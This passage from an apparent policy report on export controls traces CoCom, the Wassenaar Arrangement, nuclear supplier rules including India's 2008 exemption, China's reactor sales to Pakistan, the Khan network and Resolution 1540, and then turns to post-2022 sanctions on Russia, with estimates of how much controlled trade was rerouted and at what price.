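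Many allies thought the claim violated their sovereignty, and Britain, France and Canada passed laws to protect themselves against it. The conflict was at its worst in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies with American licences or parent companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) recounts that governments and firms in France, Britain, West Germany and Italy defied the order. The United States lifted it in November 1982, after the allies agreed to study East-West trade together.

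### The bargain with the neutral countries

A second approach was to get non-members to run controls of their own. CoCom settled on five things to ask of them, which the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists:

- certificates that confirm who is importing the goods and that they have arrived;
- controls on re-exports of listed goods that came from CoCom countries;
- controls on the country's own exports of listed goods;
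- help with checks on buyers before a licence and after shipment;
- cooperation in enforcement, including in free-trade zones and ports where goods change ships.

In return, the United States offered easier licensing. Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, the American law on these controls, required Washington to treat countries with comparable controls much as it treated CoCom members. Officials granted the benefits in stages to reward progress. One benefit let companies ship controlled goods to a cooperating government's agencies without individual licences. Another normally guaranteed an answer to a licence application within 15 days.

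| Country | First benefit | Benefits held by late 1990, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | 8 |
| Sweden | July 1987 | 3 |
| Finland | August 1987 | 8 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | 2 |
| Austria | December 1987 | 4 |

South Korea signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament took until 1989 to ratify it.

The third request on CoCom's list was the hardest to obtain. In 1987 the Academies' panel found that no agreement came close to what the United States wanted, and that most covered only goods from CoCom countries. Austria, for example, enforced the supplier's conditions on re-exports through voluntary agreements with Austrian companies, which let it cooperate without giving up its neutrality. Austria restricted its own products only to prevent shortages or price swings. Such agreements reduce diversion but do not address production outside the group. The panel concluded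 that CoCom could probably control only goods that few friendly non-members could make.

The bargain also gave neutral countries only a modest reason to cooperate. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, CoCom as a whole offered no economic reward for cooperating and imposed no real penalty for refusing. Most members rarely restricted dual-use sales to non-communist countries, and many lacked the licensing staff to treat these countries differently from one another. A neutral country that refused therefore risked slower access to American goods but could still buy from Japan or West Germany. In the threshold calculation, *v* was the extra convenience of dealing with one supplier, and it shrank as other suppliers caught up.

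Some CoCom members disliked pressing neutral countries to accept what looked like foreign jurisdiction and were slow to negotiate. The Academies' panel also pointed out that once most countries had joined a common system, a country that stayed out could profit by continuing to trade freely. Only strict controls on exports to that country would prevent this, and members had shown little willingness to impose them.

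### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known leak of the 1980s came from companies in two CoCom members, Japan and Norway, rather than through a neutral country. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The sellers obtained export approval by describing the machines as simpler models that the embargo did not cover.

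Agreements with third countries could not have prevented this, because the goods went directly from members to the Soviet Union. No one used the exceptions procedure either, so the case never came before the other members as an embargoed sale and they had no chance to object. CoCom relied on each government to check what its own companies declared, and the Academies' panel found that some governments had put too little money and staff into these checks.

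The affair came to light in 1987, just as business groups and others were pressing Congress to loosen American controls. The Multinational Monitor (1987) wrote that the affair had robbed the reform effort of momentum. It also led CoCom to examine its own members more closely. In January 1988 a working group began to define a common standard for licensing and enforcement, and in June 1990 the members promised to meet it in full by April 1991. They insisted that their systems should be equally effective but need not be identical, which made it hard to show that any particular government was failing to meet the standard.

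### What the controls cost and achieved

Consultants hired by the National Academies' panel estimated that the controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985, including $5.9 billion in lost sales to other Western countries and only $1.4 billion in lost sales to the Soviet bloc. They also estimated losses of nearly 200,000 jobs and about $17 billion of national output. These figures compare the existing controls with a world in which every CoCom country ran the same system, so they mostly measure what the United States lost by being slower and stricter than its allies, not the cost of the embargo itself. The panel presented them as a rough guide and did not base its recommendations on them.

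A change in the rules for laboratory instruments gives firmer evidence, though on a smaller scale. In April 1984 the Commerce Department lifted controls on about half the controlled categories, and eight months later it reimposed them on many of these. After adjusting for exchange rates and foreign demand, the panel's analysts found that exports rose about 7 percent above the level they would otherwise have reached. After the reversal they fell 12 percent below it, evidently because buyers had other suppliers.

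To estimate the benefits of the controls, a study for the Defense Department examined 79 proposed sales to the Soviet bloc, most of which licensing officials had refused. It estimated that the technologies would have saved the Soviet Union between $0.5 billion and $1 billion a year, and that the West would have had to spend about the same amount on defence in response. But the study did not check whether Soviet buyers had obtained the same technology elsewhere or could have used it. The department did not give the panel the data behind the estimates, and the panel doubted that the estimates deserved much weight.

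Soviet documents obtained by French intelligence show that about 70 percent of the Western items that Soviet agencies sought and obtained were under some form of security control. That share was the same in 1981–1985 as in the previous five years, when Western controls had been looser. Tighter controls may still have had an effect, because the total could have fallen while the share stayed constant. The agencies met only about a third of their requirements each year, and Western intelligence estimated that they paid at least twice the market price for illegal purchases. The panel inferred that controls raised the Soviet Union's costs and slowed it down but seldom stopped a determined effort. A leakage rate cannot be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how much the Soviet Union would have bought in an open market.

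Some critics thought the controls were too strict, and others thought they were too weak. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* argued that American producers no longer had a monopoly on powerful computers or computer-controlled machine tools, so refusing licences did not keep such products from spreading. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* complained that a 1985 law had weakened the controls by letting advanced goods go to CoCom countries without government review. The Toshiba case lends some support to the Heritage Foundation's distrust of the allies, but Toshiba Machine built its machines in Japan, so stricter checks on American exports to Japan would probably not have stopped their sale. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1983 that every such policy brings "undeniable costs" and "uncertain benefits", which fits the evidence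 better than either critic's position.

### Wassenaar: national discretion for everything

CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, and has had 42 since India joined in 2017. Like CoCom, it has no treaty and decides by consensus, but it has no official target countries and its members do not review each other's sales. Under its founding document, the *Initial Elements*, each member decides for itself whether to grant or refuse a licence for any item on the list. CoCom had allowed this national discretion only for less sensitive goods.

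The main check on this freedom is a duty to share information. Members report licences they have refused, with individual reports for the more sensitive dual-use goods. A refusal does not bind other members, but one that approves an essentially identical sale within three years is expected to tell the group within 60 days. This report can embarrass a government that takes business its partners turned down, but it cannot stop the sale, because it follows the approval and the goods may already have left.

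China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are all important to the trade in chips, and none of them belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Taiwan and Singapore still base much of their control lists on those of the international regimes. But non-members have no vote on the Wassenaar list and no right to see members' reports of refusals, so a buyer refused by one member can try a supplier in a non-member country who may not know about the refusal.

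### Matching national controls since 2022

Russia's membership became a much larger problem after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Most other members were trying to cut off its supply of advanced technology, but Russia could still veto any addition to the common list. The group agreed on some technical updates, but proposals to control important new technologies stalled.

Governments that wanted these controls began to adopt them separately. During 2024 Britain, France and Canada introduced national controls on quantum computers, and Britain and Canada also covered technology for a new generation of chips. The United States issued similar controls that September but waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent ones, an incentive much like the one in section 5(k). Japan and the Netherlands had already controlled chipmaking equipment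 under national law in 2023.

In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers and several kinds of chipmaking equipment to the European Union's common control list, which until then had mostly followed the international regimes. It did so without waiting for Russia's consent in Wassenaar. The change took effect that November and extended the controls to EU members that had not adopted their own.

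Matching controls avoid the veto, but they bring back some of CoCom's difficulties with neutral countries. A Wassenaar member that doesn't adopt them can lawfully sell the same technology, and it doesn't have to report the sale under the arrangement because the item is not on the common list. Each government also writes its own version, so definitions and dates can differ.

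## Nuclear exports: exemptions for states outside the treaty, and the Khan network

CoCom and Wassenaar rested only on informal understandings, but nuclear suppliers also have a treaty. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and is the model for some proposed agreements on AI chips. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which tested a device before 1967. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons.

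India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All three have nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed it. They could not have joined with a reservation allowing them to build nuclear weapons, because it would have defeated the treaty's purpose. Because none of them had tested a nuclear device before 1967, the treaty's trade rules class them as non-nuclear-weapon states.

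### What a buyer outside the treaty must accept

Article III.2 bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting checks and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

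This rule leaves outsiders with lighter obligations than members. Under Article III.1 (UNODA, *Text of the Treaty*), a non-nuclear-weapon party accepts safeguards on the material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. An outsider has to accept them only on what it buys and on material produced using those purchases. It could therefore import an inspected reactor and still make weapons in its own uninspected plants.

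The treaty did not define the equipment it covered, so 15 supplier states began meeting in Vienna in 1971 to agree on a list. The group, which became known as the Zangger Committee, set three conditions for exports to states outside the treaty (Zangger Committee, 2000). The buyer must not divert the material to weapons, must accept safeguards on it, and must not re-export the goods to another state outside the treaty unless that state also accepts safeguards.

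India exposed the weakness of this approach in 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device after promising Canada and the United States that it would use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes. Suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an informal body that decides by consensus. In the 1970s, its members could not agree to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities.

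In April 1992, the 27 states of the Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Warsaw and agreed to require full-scope safeguards. Under the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), a non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its "current and future peaceful nuclear activities" before members sell it listed goods. The rule exempts supplies essential to the safety of existing plants and does not apply to older agreements and contracts. In 1995, the NPT's parties endorsed the same condition for new supply.

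The rules now in use differ mainly in how much of the buyer's nuclear programme inspectors may see:

| Basis for the sale | What the outsider must place under safeguards |
|---|---|
| Article III.2 alone | The imports and the material they produce |
| NSG rule of 1992 | All its peaceful nuclear activities |
| India's exemption of 2008 | The civilian plants India has chosen to list |
| An agreement older than the NSG rule | The imports and the material they produce |

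### Why the ban did not bring India in

The 1992 rule shut India out of most nuclear trade. India had little uranium of its own, so the ban left its reactors short of fuel. Its Department of Atomic Energy acknowledged in an answer to parliament that the shortage had reduced electricity output. The reactors ran at 61 percent of capacity in 2009–10, when imports had barely begun, and at 79 percent two years later.

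India still did not join the NPT. Joining would have required it to give up its nuclear weapons. The threshold calculation used for the Montreal Protocol implies that even a complete ban by every supplier will not persuade a government to join if it values its weapons more than all the nuclear trade it could lose. Pakistan made the same choice as India. Israel has no nuclear power stations, so it had less nuclear trade to lose.

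Members also used the gaps in the rule. Russia sold India two reactors for Kudankulam under a 1988 agreement, and in 2001 it supplied fuel for the Tarapur plant under the safety exception, although most other members objected.

### The exemption of 2008

In July 2005 the United States and India agreed to open up civil nuclear trade, which required a change in the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The group approved the change on 6 September 2008. *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lets members sell listed goods to India for use in civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. Members must tell one another about the sales they approve.

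The decision lists what India had undertaken in return:

- to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and accept safeguards on the civilian plants;
- to sign an additional protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and access;
- to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, from states that lack it;
- to control its own exports by the NSG's lists and guidelines;
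- to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty ending the production of bomb material.

More than a dozen members, including China and Japan, had resisted at first, according to CBS News. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* reports that Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led calls to end trade automatically if India held another nuclear test and to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India. India demanded a "clean" exemption. Heavy American pressure reduced the opposition to Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which gave way after India's foreign minister restated his country's promises. Austria called those promises decisive.

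The final text contains neither addition. The group must meet if a member thinks circumstances require it, but any decision to stop trade needs consensus. New Zealand declared that an Indian test would make the exemption "null and void", and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. These statements do not bind France or Russia. American law requires the United States to stop its own trade after a test, unless the president intervenes.

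India's exemption has no expiry date, and any one of the country's suppliers can stop it from being withdrawn. It is therefore almost as durable as one India had declared for itself.

The objectors later got part of what they wanted. In 2011 the group revised its guidelines to make NPT membership a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology. The revised guidelines appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011).

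### India imported uranium but few reactors

The first uranium, about 60 tonnes from the French company Areva, arrived in the financial year 2008–09. By 2024–25 India had imported 18,843 tonnes under safeguards, according to a government answer reported in the Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*. Electricity output from imported fuel rose from 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 to 39.2 billion in 2024–25.

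Some states that had opposed the exemption or hesitated over it later signed nuclear agreements with India (Kumar, *Can the Shanti Act kickstart India's nuclear renaissance?*, 2026). Australia, which has some of the world's largest uranium deposits, settled the terms for long-term supply in July 2026, according to an Indian government release (PIB, *भारत के स्वच्छ ऊर्जा कार्यक्रम के लिए दीर्घकालिक ऑस्ट्रेलियाई यूरेनियम*, 2026).

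Foreign reactors have been much slower to follow. Suppliers announced at least six large projects in the first years, but apart from Russia's at Kudankulam, they have produced almost nothing. India set aside two sites for American companies, and a French plant at Jaitapur was still a proposal in June 2026. A 2010 Indian law exposed equipment suppliers to heavy claims after an accident, and ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026) says this kept foreign companies away. India replaced the law in December 2025, but The Indian Express' *Govt pitch to US nuclear mission* reports that the high cost of imported reactors remains an obstacle. The United States did most to win the exemption, but the early gains went largely to uranium exporters such as Kazakhstan and Canada.

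India has also bought more fuel than its reactors need. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, puts the needs of the 14 operating reactors under safeguards at about 800 tonnes a year. India imported just over 7,600 tonnes in about three years to early 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Indian minister provides uranium, construction updates*, and the government said it was building a reserve. A large reserve weakens the threat that New Zealand and others relied on, because India's reactors could run for years even if suppliers cut off fuel after a nuclear test.

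### China's reactors in Pakistan

When China joined the NSG in 2004, it had already contracted to supply Pakistan with two reactors, Chashma-1 and Chashma-2. Hibbs (2011), in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, cites people present at the time who said China told the group it had no intention of selling Pakistan any more power reactors and listed the goods it was still committed to supply. By 2010 China was preparing to build two more reactors there.

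China did not ask for an exemption for its sale of reactors to Pakistan. In 2010 it said the sale rested on a 2003 contract, according to The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal*. A diplomat told Dawn that, at the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 meeting, China said the new reactors came under an agreement "grandfathered when they joined in 2004" and that it had nothing more to explain. The United States replied that the sale appeared to go beyond what the group had accepted in 2004, but it could do little more than object because the group's guidelines are voluntary.

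The wording of the guidelines gives China a better case than its critics usually acknowledge. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (2000) applies the full-safeguards rule to late joiners only for "agreements" they draw up after joining. China and Pakistan signed their cooperation agreement in 1986, before China joined. CASS, a Pakistani think tank, points out that the agreement has no end date and no limit on the number of reactors. Read literally, the clause could exempt Chinese sales to Pakistan indefinitely.

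The same guidelines count against that reading, because they call for suppliers to work towards full safeguards as early as possible under their old agreements. New reactor sales without that condition do the opposite. The other members also say they admitted China on the understanding that it would stop at two reactors, but that understanding has never appeared in a public text, which makes it hard to enforce.

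China's grandfathering claim protects a framework under which it and Pakistan can keep signing new contracts, whereas even the ivory amnesty of 1986 had a deadline and a count of tusks. By 2023 Pakistan was running six Chinese-built reactors, four at Chashma and two at Karachi, and that June the two countries agreed on a fifth for Chashma. The IAEA inspects these plants, as Article III.2 requires, but not Pakistan's military ones.

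### Did the exemption weaken the rule?

Supporters of the Indian exemption argue that the ban had failed to bring India into the treaty, so members gave up little and gained some control. India had kept its weapons through 34 years of restrictions. Under its separation plan, it offered to place 14 of the 22 reactors it was running or building under safeguards, and only six of those were already subject to them. It also agreed to follow the NSG's export rules, which matters because a country outside the treaty with advanced technology can become a supplier itself. The Heritage Foundation added that the deal would strengthen ties with a democracy that shared American interests.

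Several of India's other promises required little of it. It had observed its test moratorium since 1998, and it already had a policy of not exporting enrichment technology. Its additional protocol is much shorter than the standard one. In a paper on the draft, the IAEA (2014) shows that clause 16 of the model is clause 8 in India's version. The Arms Control Association called such a protocol largely symbolic for a country that keeps its weapons plants closed to inspectors.

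A more serious objection is that imported uranium frees Indian uranium for bombs. India runs its safeguarded reactors on imports and its other reactors on domestic ore, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If the civilian reactors had stayed open without imports, they would have competed with the weapons programme for the same scarce ore. But the rise in reactor use suggests that some of the imports produced electricity India would not otherwise have generated. The exemption therefore loosened a limit on India's weapons programme, but by less than the full tonnage imported. Nobody outside the Indian government knows how much of the freed ore went into weapons.

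The American deal with India more clearly weakened the rule itself. Hibbs writes that China and Pakistan saw the deal as a "game changer". Pakistan demanded the same rights, and members that had just waived the rule for India could not easily hold China to it. China's argument rests on the 1986 agreement and the grandfathering clause, which are both older than the American deal, but the deal made that argument much harder to resist. India and Pakistan, the two states outside the treaty that want nuclear power, can now buy reactors while keeping uninspected weapons plants, roughly what Article III.2 allowed before 1992.

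In 2011, Hibbs and two colleagues proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group publish criteria that any state without full safeguards could meet in order to trade. India, Pakistan and Israel would face the same terms, and the group could ask for more than it had obtained from India alone. The group did not adopt the idea for trade, and a similar dispute has held up India's bid for membership. Today Headline's *IAEA chief backs India's entry into nuke club NSG* lists China and New Zealand among the doubters in March 2025, and Russia restated its support for India's bid that December. If India joined first, it could veto Pakistan's entry.

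### The Khan network

India and Pakistan bought reactors openly from governments, but Libya tried to buy a uranium enrichment plant in secret from a private network led by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s Khan took designs for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from his workplace in the Netherlands and used them to build up Pakistan's weapons programme. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

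The network spread the Libyan order over several countries. Khan's circle provided the designs and expertise. A Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai arranged orders, payments and shipping, and an engineering company in Malaysia made parts under a contract worth about $3.5 million. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were both NPT parties, but neither belonged to the NSG or had a comprehensive export-control law. Article III.2 binds governments, so it could not stop private sales that officials had no legal power to check.

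The network also had participants in Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa, all of which were NSG members by the time of the Libyan order. Companies there could supply equipment or skills without selling anything as obvious as a reactor. As in the Toshiba case, the effectiveness of the common list depended on how well each member checked its own companies.

In October 2003 American and British intelligence followed a cargo from Dubai on a German-owned ship, the BBC China. At the German government's request the owner diverted the ship to Taranto in Italy, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. They missed one container, which reached Libya in March 2004, after Libya had renounced its weapons programme in December 2003. The seizure probably hastened that decision but cannot fully explain it, because Libya had opened talks with Britain and the United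 States in March 2003.

Malaysian police concluded in February 2004 that the company had not known what the parts were for and believed it was serving the oil and gas industry. IAEA investigators found suppliers in many countries, some of which also did not know what their goods were for. They also found that the network had copied sensitive designs into electronic form, so seizing the hardware could not guarantee that the designs were gone. Khan confessed on Pakistani television that same month and said he had acted without official approval. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and the government never let foreign investigators question him in person, so the role of the Pakistani state remains disputed.

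### Resolution 1540

The United Nations Security Council responded on 28 April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which bars states from helping private groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to have laws that forbid such groups to make or obtain these weapons, and to control the export, transit, re-export and financing of related goods.

A treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, but all UN members have agreed in advance to carry out the Security Council's decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 under that chapter in 2004, so the resolution binds India, Israel and Pakistan as well as the countries where Khan's traders worked. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favour and passed an export-control law that September.

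Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all states to have "appropriate effective" controls, but each state decides what that means. The resolution encourages national control lists without imposing a common one. It also does not cover sales like China's reactor exports to Pakistan, because a government that licenses such an export is applying its own controls.

A committee of the Council tracks the results in a table of laws and measures for each country. By its 2016 review, 176 of the 193 UN members had submitted at least one report. The committee has recorded steady growth in legislation, but states have more often passed general bans on weapons than detailed rules on transit, brokering and finance, the services Khan's network bought in Dubai. The two best-known hubs eventually passed export-control laws, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010.

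These records are better evidence of legislation than of enforcement. They rely heavily on what governments report about themselves, and a country can fill in most of the table without ever stopping a shipment. Many of the states with the largest gaps have no nuclear industry and few trained customs officers. A licensing system costs these states money and mainly protects other countries. The committee can put them in touch with donors but cannot itself impose penalties.

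## Chips and other controlled goods to Russia since 2022

The Security Council could bind every state with Resolution 1540 because no permanent member vetoed it. Russia is a permanent member, so the governments that restricted exports to it after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had to act under their own laws. They coordinated their lists but signed no treaty, and they had no legal power to stop other countries from selling to Russia.

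The coalition consists of the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland, according to the first edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a series from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics. China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates stayed out. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan also stayed out, and they belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move between them with few checks.

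### The lists

Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, collected the export bans of 35 countries and found that they covered 36 percent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. The countries' lists differed considerably. Many bans also applied to only part of a product category. For example, a European company could still sell Russia prosecco but not champagne. Most EU packages let companies finish existing contracts, sometimes into the following year.

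The most important goods are on the Common High Priority list, a set of 50 product codes shared by the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Chips are in the top tier because Russia needs them for precision weapons but does not make them, and few other countries do. The lower tiers include radio and navigation equipment, other electronic parts, bearings, optics, and computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools that cut metal parts precisely.

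### The foreign direct product rule

Western companies make many of their chips in Asian countries outside the coalition, so a ban on exports from coalition countries would not cover them. The United States controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies American export controls to an item made entirely abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose major equipment is such a product.

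The version for Russia, which dates from February 2022, adds the condition that the seller must know, or have reason to know, that the item is going to Russia. If a Malaysian factory makes a chip with American machines, a Hong Kong distributor needs an American licence to sell it to a buyer in Moscow, even if neither Malaysia nor Hong Kong restricts the sale. Chip factories almost everywhere use some American machines or design software, so the rule covers most of the world's chips.

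The United States exempted exports from countries that adopted similar controls. Companies in those countries deal with their own governments instead of the US government. The exemption gave allies a reason to match the American rules and avoided a repeat of the 1982 pipeline dispute.

Enforcement abroad depends on local officials, as it did for re-export licences in the CoCom years. Without their help, the United States can still blacklist a trader, prosecute anyone who comes within reach of American courts, or pressure the trader's bank. The rule therefore most affects companies that need American suppliers, customers or dollars, and a small trading firm set up to serve Russia may need none of them.

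### Separating rerouting from ordinary trade

After the invasion, exports from Europe to Central Asia and the Caucasus surged. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* argued that the increase was far larger than local demand could explain, but called its evidence circumstantial.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, used monthly data on EU and British exports from 2017 to 2023 to rule out ordinary growth. They compared sanctioned goods sent to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan with other goods sent there, to account for local booms, and with the same goods sent to the rest of the world, to account for worldwide booms in a product. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries still grew about 25 to 45 percent more than those of other goods, and the gap began to open in April 2022.

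Many of these goods never reached the country named on their papers. European customs recorded exports to Armenia, for example, that Armenian customs never recorded as arriving. The usual land route passes through Russia, so a trader could unload the goods there and save the cost of a trip to the Caucasus and back. For one class of vehicle parts, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had normally recorded 89 to 110 percent of what Europe reported sending, but in 2022 they recorded only 30 percent. About half of the abnormal exports to the three countries were missing from the destination countries' import records.

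European export data do not include a Western phone made in China and sold by a trader in Hong Kong. In *Decision to leave*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024) therefore used Russian customs records that list the trademark on each shipment. They counted a sale as rerouted if a trader in a neutral country sold a Western brand, which had almost never happened before 2022. Nearly a quarter of Western-branded imports under sanctions arrived through combinations of brand, product and exporting country that were new to the records. But these records largely omit trade within Russia's customs union, so the study misses most of the Central Asian route.

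Egorov and colleagues used records that give both the country of shipment and the country of origin, so they could distinguish rerouted goods, such as a German machine shipped from Turkey, from substitutes, such as a Turkish machine that replaces it. Imports of banned goods from sanctioning countries fell by 55 percent relative to other trade, and imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia rose by nearly 150 percent. Goods made outside the country that shipped them accounted for almost all of that rise, and goods originally from sanctioning countries accounted for about two-thirds of it.

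Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, reached a different conclusion using a gravity model, a standard method for estimating trade between pairs of countries. Ito checked product by product whether a country that imported more of a good from the EU also exported more of it to Russia. The link was mostly positive but very weak for Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, China, India and Turkey. When imports from the EU rose 1 percent, exports to Russia typically rose 0.02 or 0.03 percent. Ito concluded that Russia had replaced EU exports much more with goods from other suppliers than with re-exported EU goods.

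The second edition of the KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) focuses on the 50 high-priority codes. It uses export data reported by Russia's trading partners because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022. This method cannot identify rerouting through Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, which buy so much from the coalition that goods passed on to Russia do not stand out.

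| Study | Trade covered | How much came back | Mark-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues, *Lost in transit* | EU and British sanctioned goods through three countries, 2022–23 | 10 percent or less of lost direct trade | Unit prices of the three countries' exports to Russia up about 70 percent |
| Chupilkin and colleagues, *Decision to leave* | Western-branded industrial and dual-use goods, by 2023 | About 20 percent through traders in neutral countries | About 25 percent on Western brands, relative to neutral ones |
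| Egorov and colleagues | All sanctioned products, to 2023 | About half | – |
| Ito | Three EU lists of goods with possible military uses | About half of the 2022 loss, mostly from other suppliers | – |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | 50 high-priority codes | Total imports still below pre-war levels | Under 50 percent above world prices for most of the war |

The 10 percent figure covers only one route, whereas the two estimates of about half also include replacement goods. Egorov and colleagues' estimate comes from a rough comparison of the 55 percent fall in direct imports with a 27 percent fall in imports of the same products from all countries. If sanctioning countries supplied 80 percent of a product before the war, a 55 percent cut in their sales would remove 44 percent of all imports. A total fall of 27 percent would then mean that other imports offset 39 percent of the loss rather than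 half.

Egorov and colleagues have better evidence than Ito on where the goods came from, because their records give the origin directly. Ito's test also misses Western goods made in Asia, which never pass through the EU. But Egorov and colleagues' data end in 2023, and Russia's sources of military goods have changed since then. KSE's *Russian Sanctions Circumvention* (2026) estimates that producers outside the coalition now supply about 67 percent of high-priority imports, up from 55 percent in 2023. The share made in coalition countries and resold through intermediaries fell from 21 to 16 percent. Most of the remainder probably comes from Western companies' factories in other countries. Rerouting seems to have mattered most in the first two years, while Russia was finding new suppliers.

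### A leakage rate for large cars

The averages hide large differences between products. In *Lost in transit*, Chupilkin and colleagues give figures for cars with large engines. Direct exports to Russia fell by $606 million, while exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by $274 million from almost nothing. The leakage rate through these countries is therefore

274 / 606 = 0.45, or 45 percent.

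Because the increase started near zero, ordinary growth can explain little of it. The true rate would be lower if some of the cars stayed in the three countries, and higher if the calculation included cars that went through Turkey or the Emirates and Chinese cars that Russians bought instead. Extra laptop exports to the three countries exceeded the lost direct sales. The rate was above 50 percent for more than 450 product lines.

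### How much Russia still imports, and at what price

Risinger and Hilgenstock report that Russia's imports of high-priority goods fell by more than half in value for an extended period and have not returned to pre-war levels. *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, from the American think tank CSIS, instead finds that imports of sensitive goods largely recovered within a year. It puts these imports at several billion dollars a month, so it probably counts a much broader set of goods.

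Neither total is reliable. Sellers have good reason to hide exports to Russia, and Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts these exports, so the fall is probably smaller than it appears. But a recovery in dollars overstates the recovery in goods when prices have risen. If Russia spends as much as before but pays 50 percent more for each item, it gets a third fewer items.

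China's share of Russia's high-priority imports rose from 25–30 percent before the war to 75–85 percent. In 2025 Russia paid about four times as much for these goods as China's other customers did. The premium was much smaller when measured against world prices and across all suppliers, partly because Russia paid its non-Chinese suppliers little or nothing extra for many electronic goods.

The 300 percent premium probably overstates what the controls cost Russia. In 2021, Russian buyers were already paying China more than other customers did. A single product code can also include both cheap and advanced models, and Russia may now buy from China the advanced models it used to buy in Europe. Chupilkin and colleagues compared prices with earlier trends and found that, by 2023, the sanctioned dual-use and industrial goods China exported to Russia had become only 10 to 15 percent more expensive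 relative to other goods.

Other estimates of the cost are also modest. The 25 percent mark-up on Western brands applied to roughly 35 percent of Russia's imports, which implies that the total import bill rose by about 8 percent. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) reports a sharper initial shock, with Russian import prices rising by 15.7 percent in a single quarter of 2022, but finds that Russia's new suppliers were not more expensive than its old ones.

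### Secondary sanctions on banks

Secondary sanctions penalise foreign companies or banks for dealing with a sanctioned buyer, even if the deal is legal where they operate. In December 2023 the United States threatened, by executive order, to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they handled transactions for Russia's military industry. ThePrint reports that a bank could lose access even if it handled such transactions unknowingly.

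A bank earns little from one shipment of electronics but may need dollars for much of its other business. If the threshold calculation for the Montreal Protocol is applied to the bank, *v* is its entire dollar business instead of its income from the controlled goods. Banks had already slowed rerouting before the order. Chupilkin and colleagues found less rerouting of goods that companies usually buy with letters of credit, payment guarantees that require banks to check both parties.

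Banks in Turkey, China, the Emirates and Central Asia reportedly reacted quickly, delaying or refusing Russian payments, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's guide, *Impact of recent US secondary sanctions authority targeting foreign financial institutions*. Turkey's total exports to Russia fell by a third in the first quarter of 2024. Its exports of militarily useful goods to Russia and neighbouring countries fell by 40 percent, to $93 million, so traders had not simply moved the goods through Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan or Georgia. Mind's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade* cites the Financial Times for these figures.

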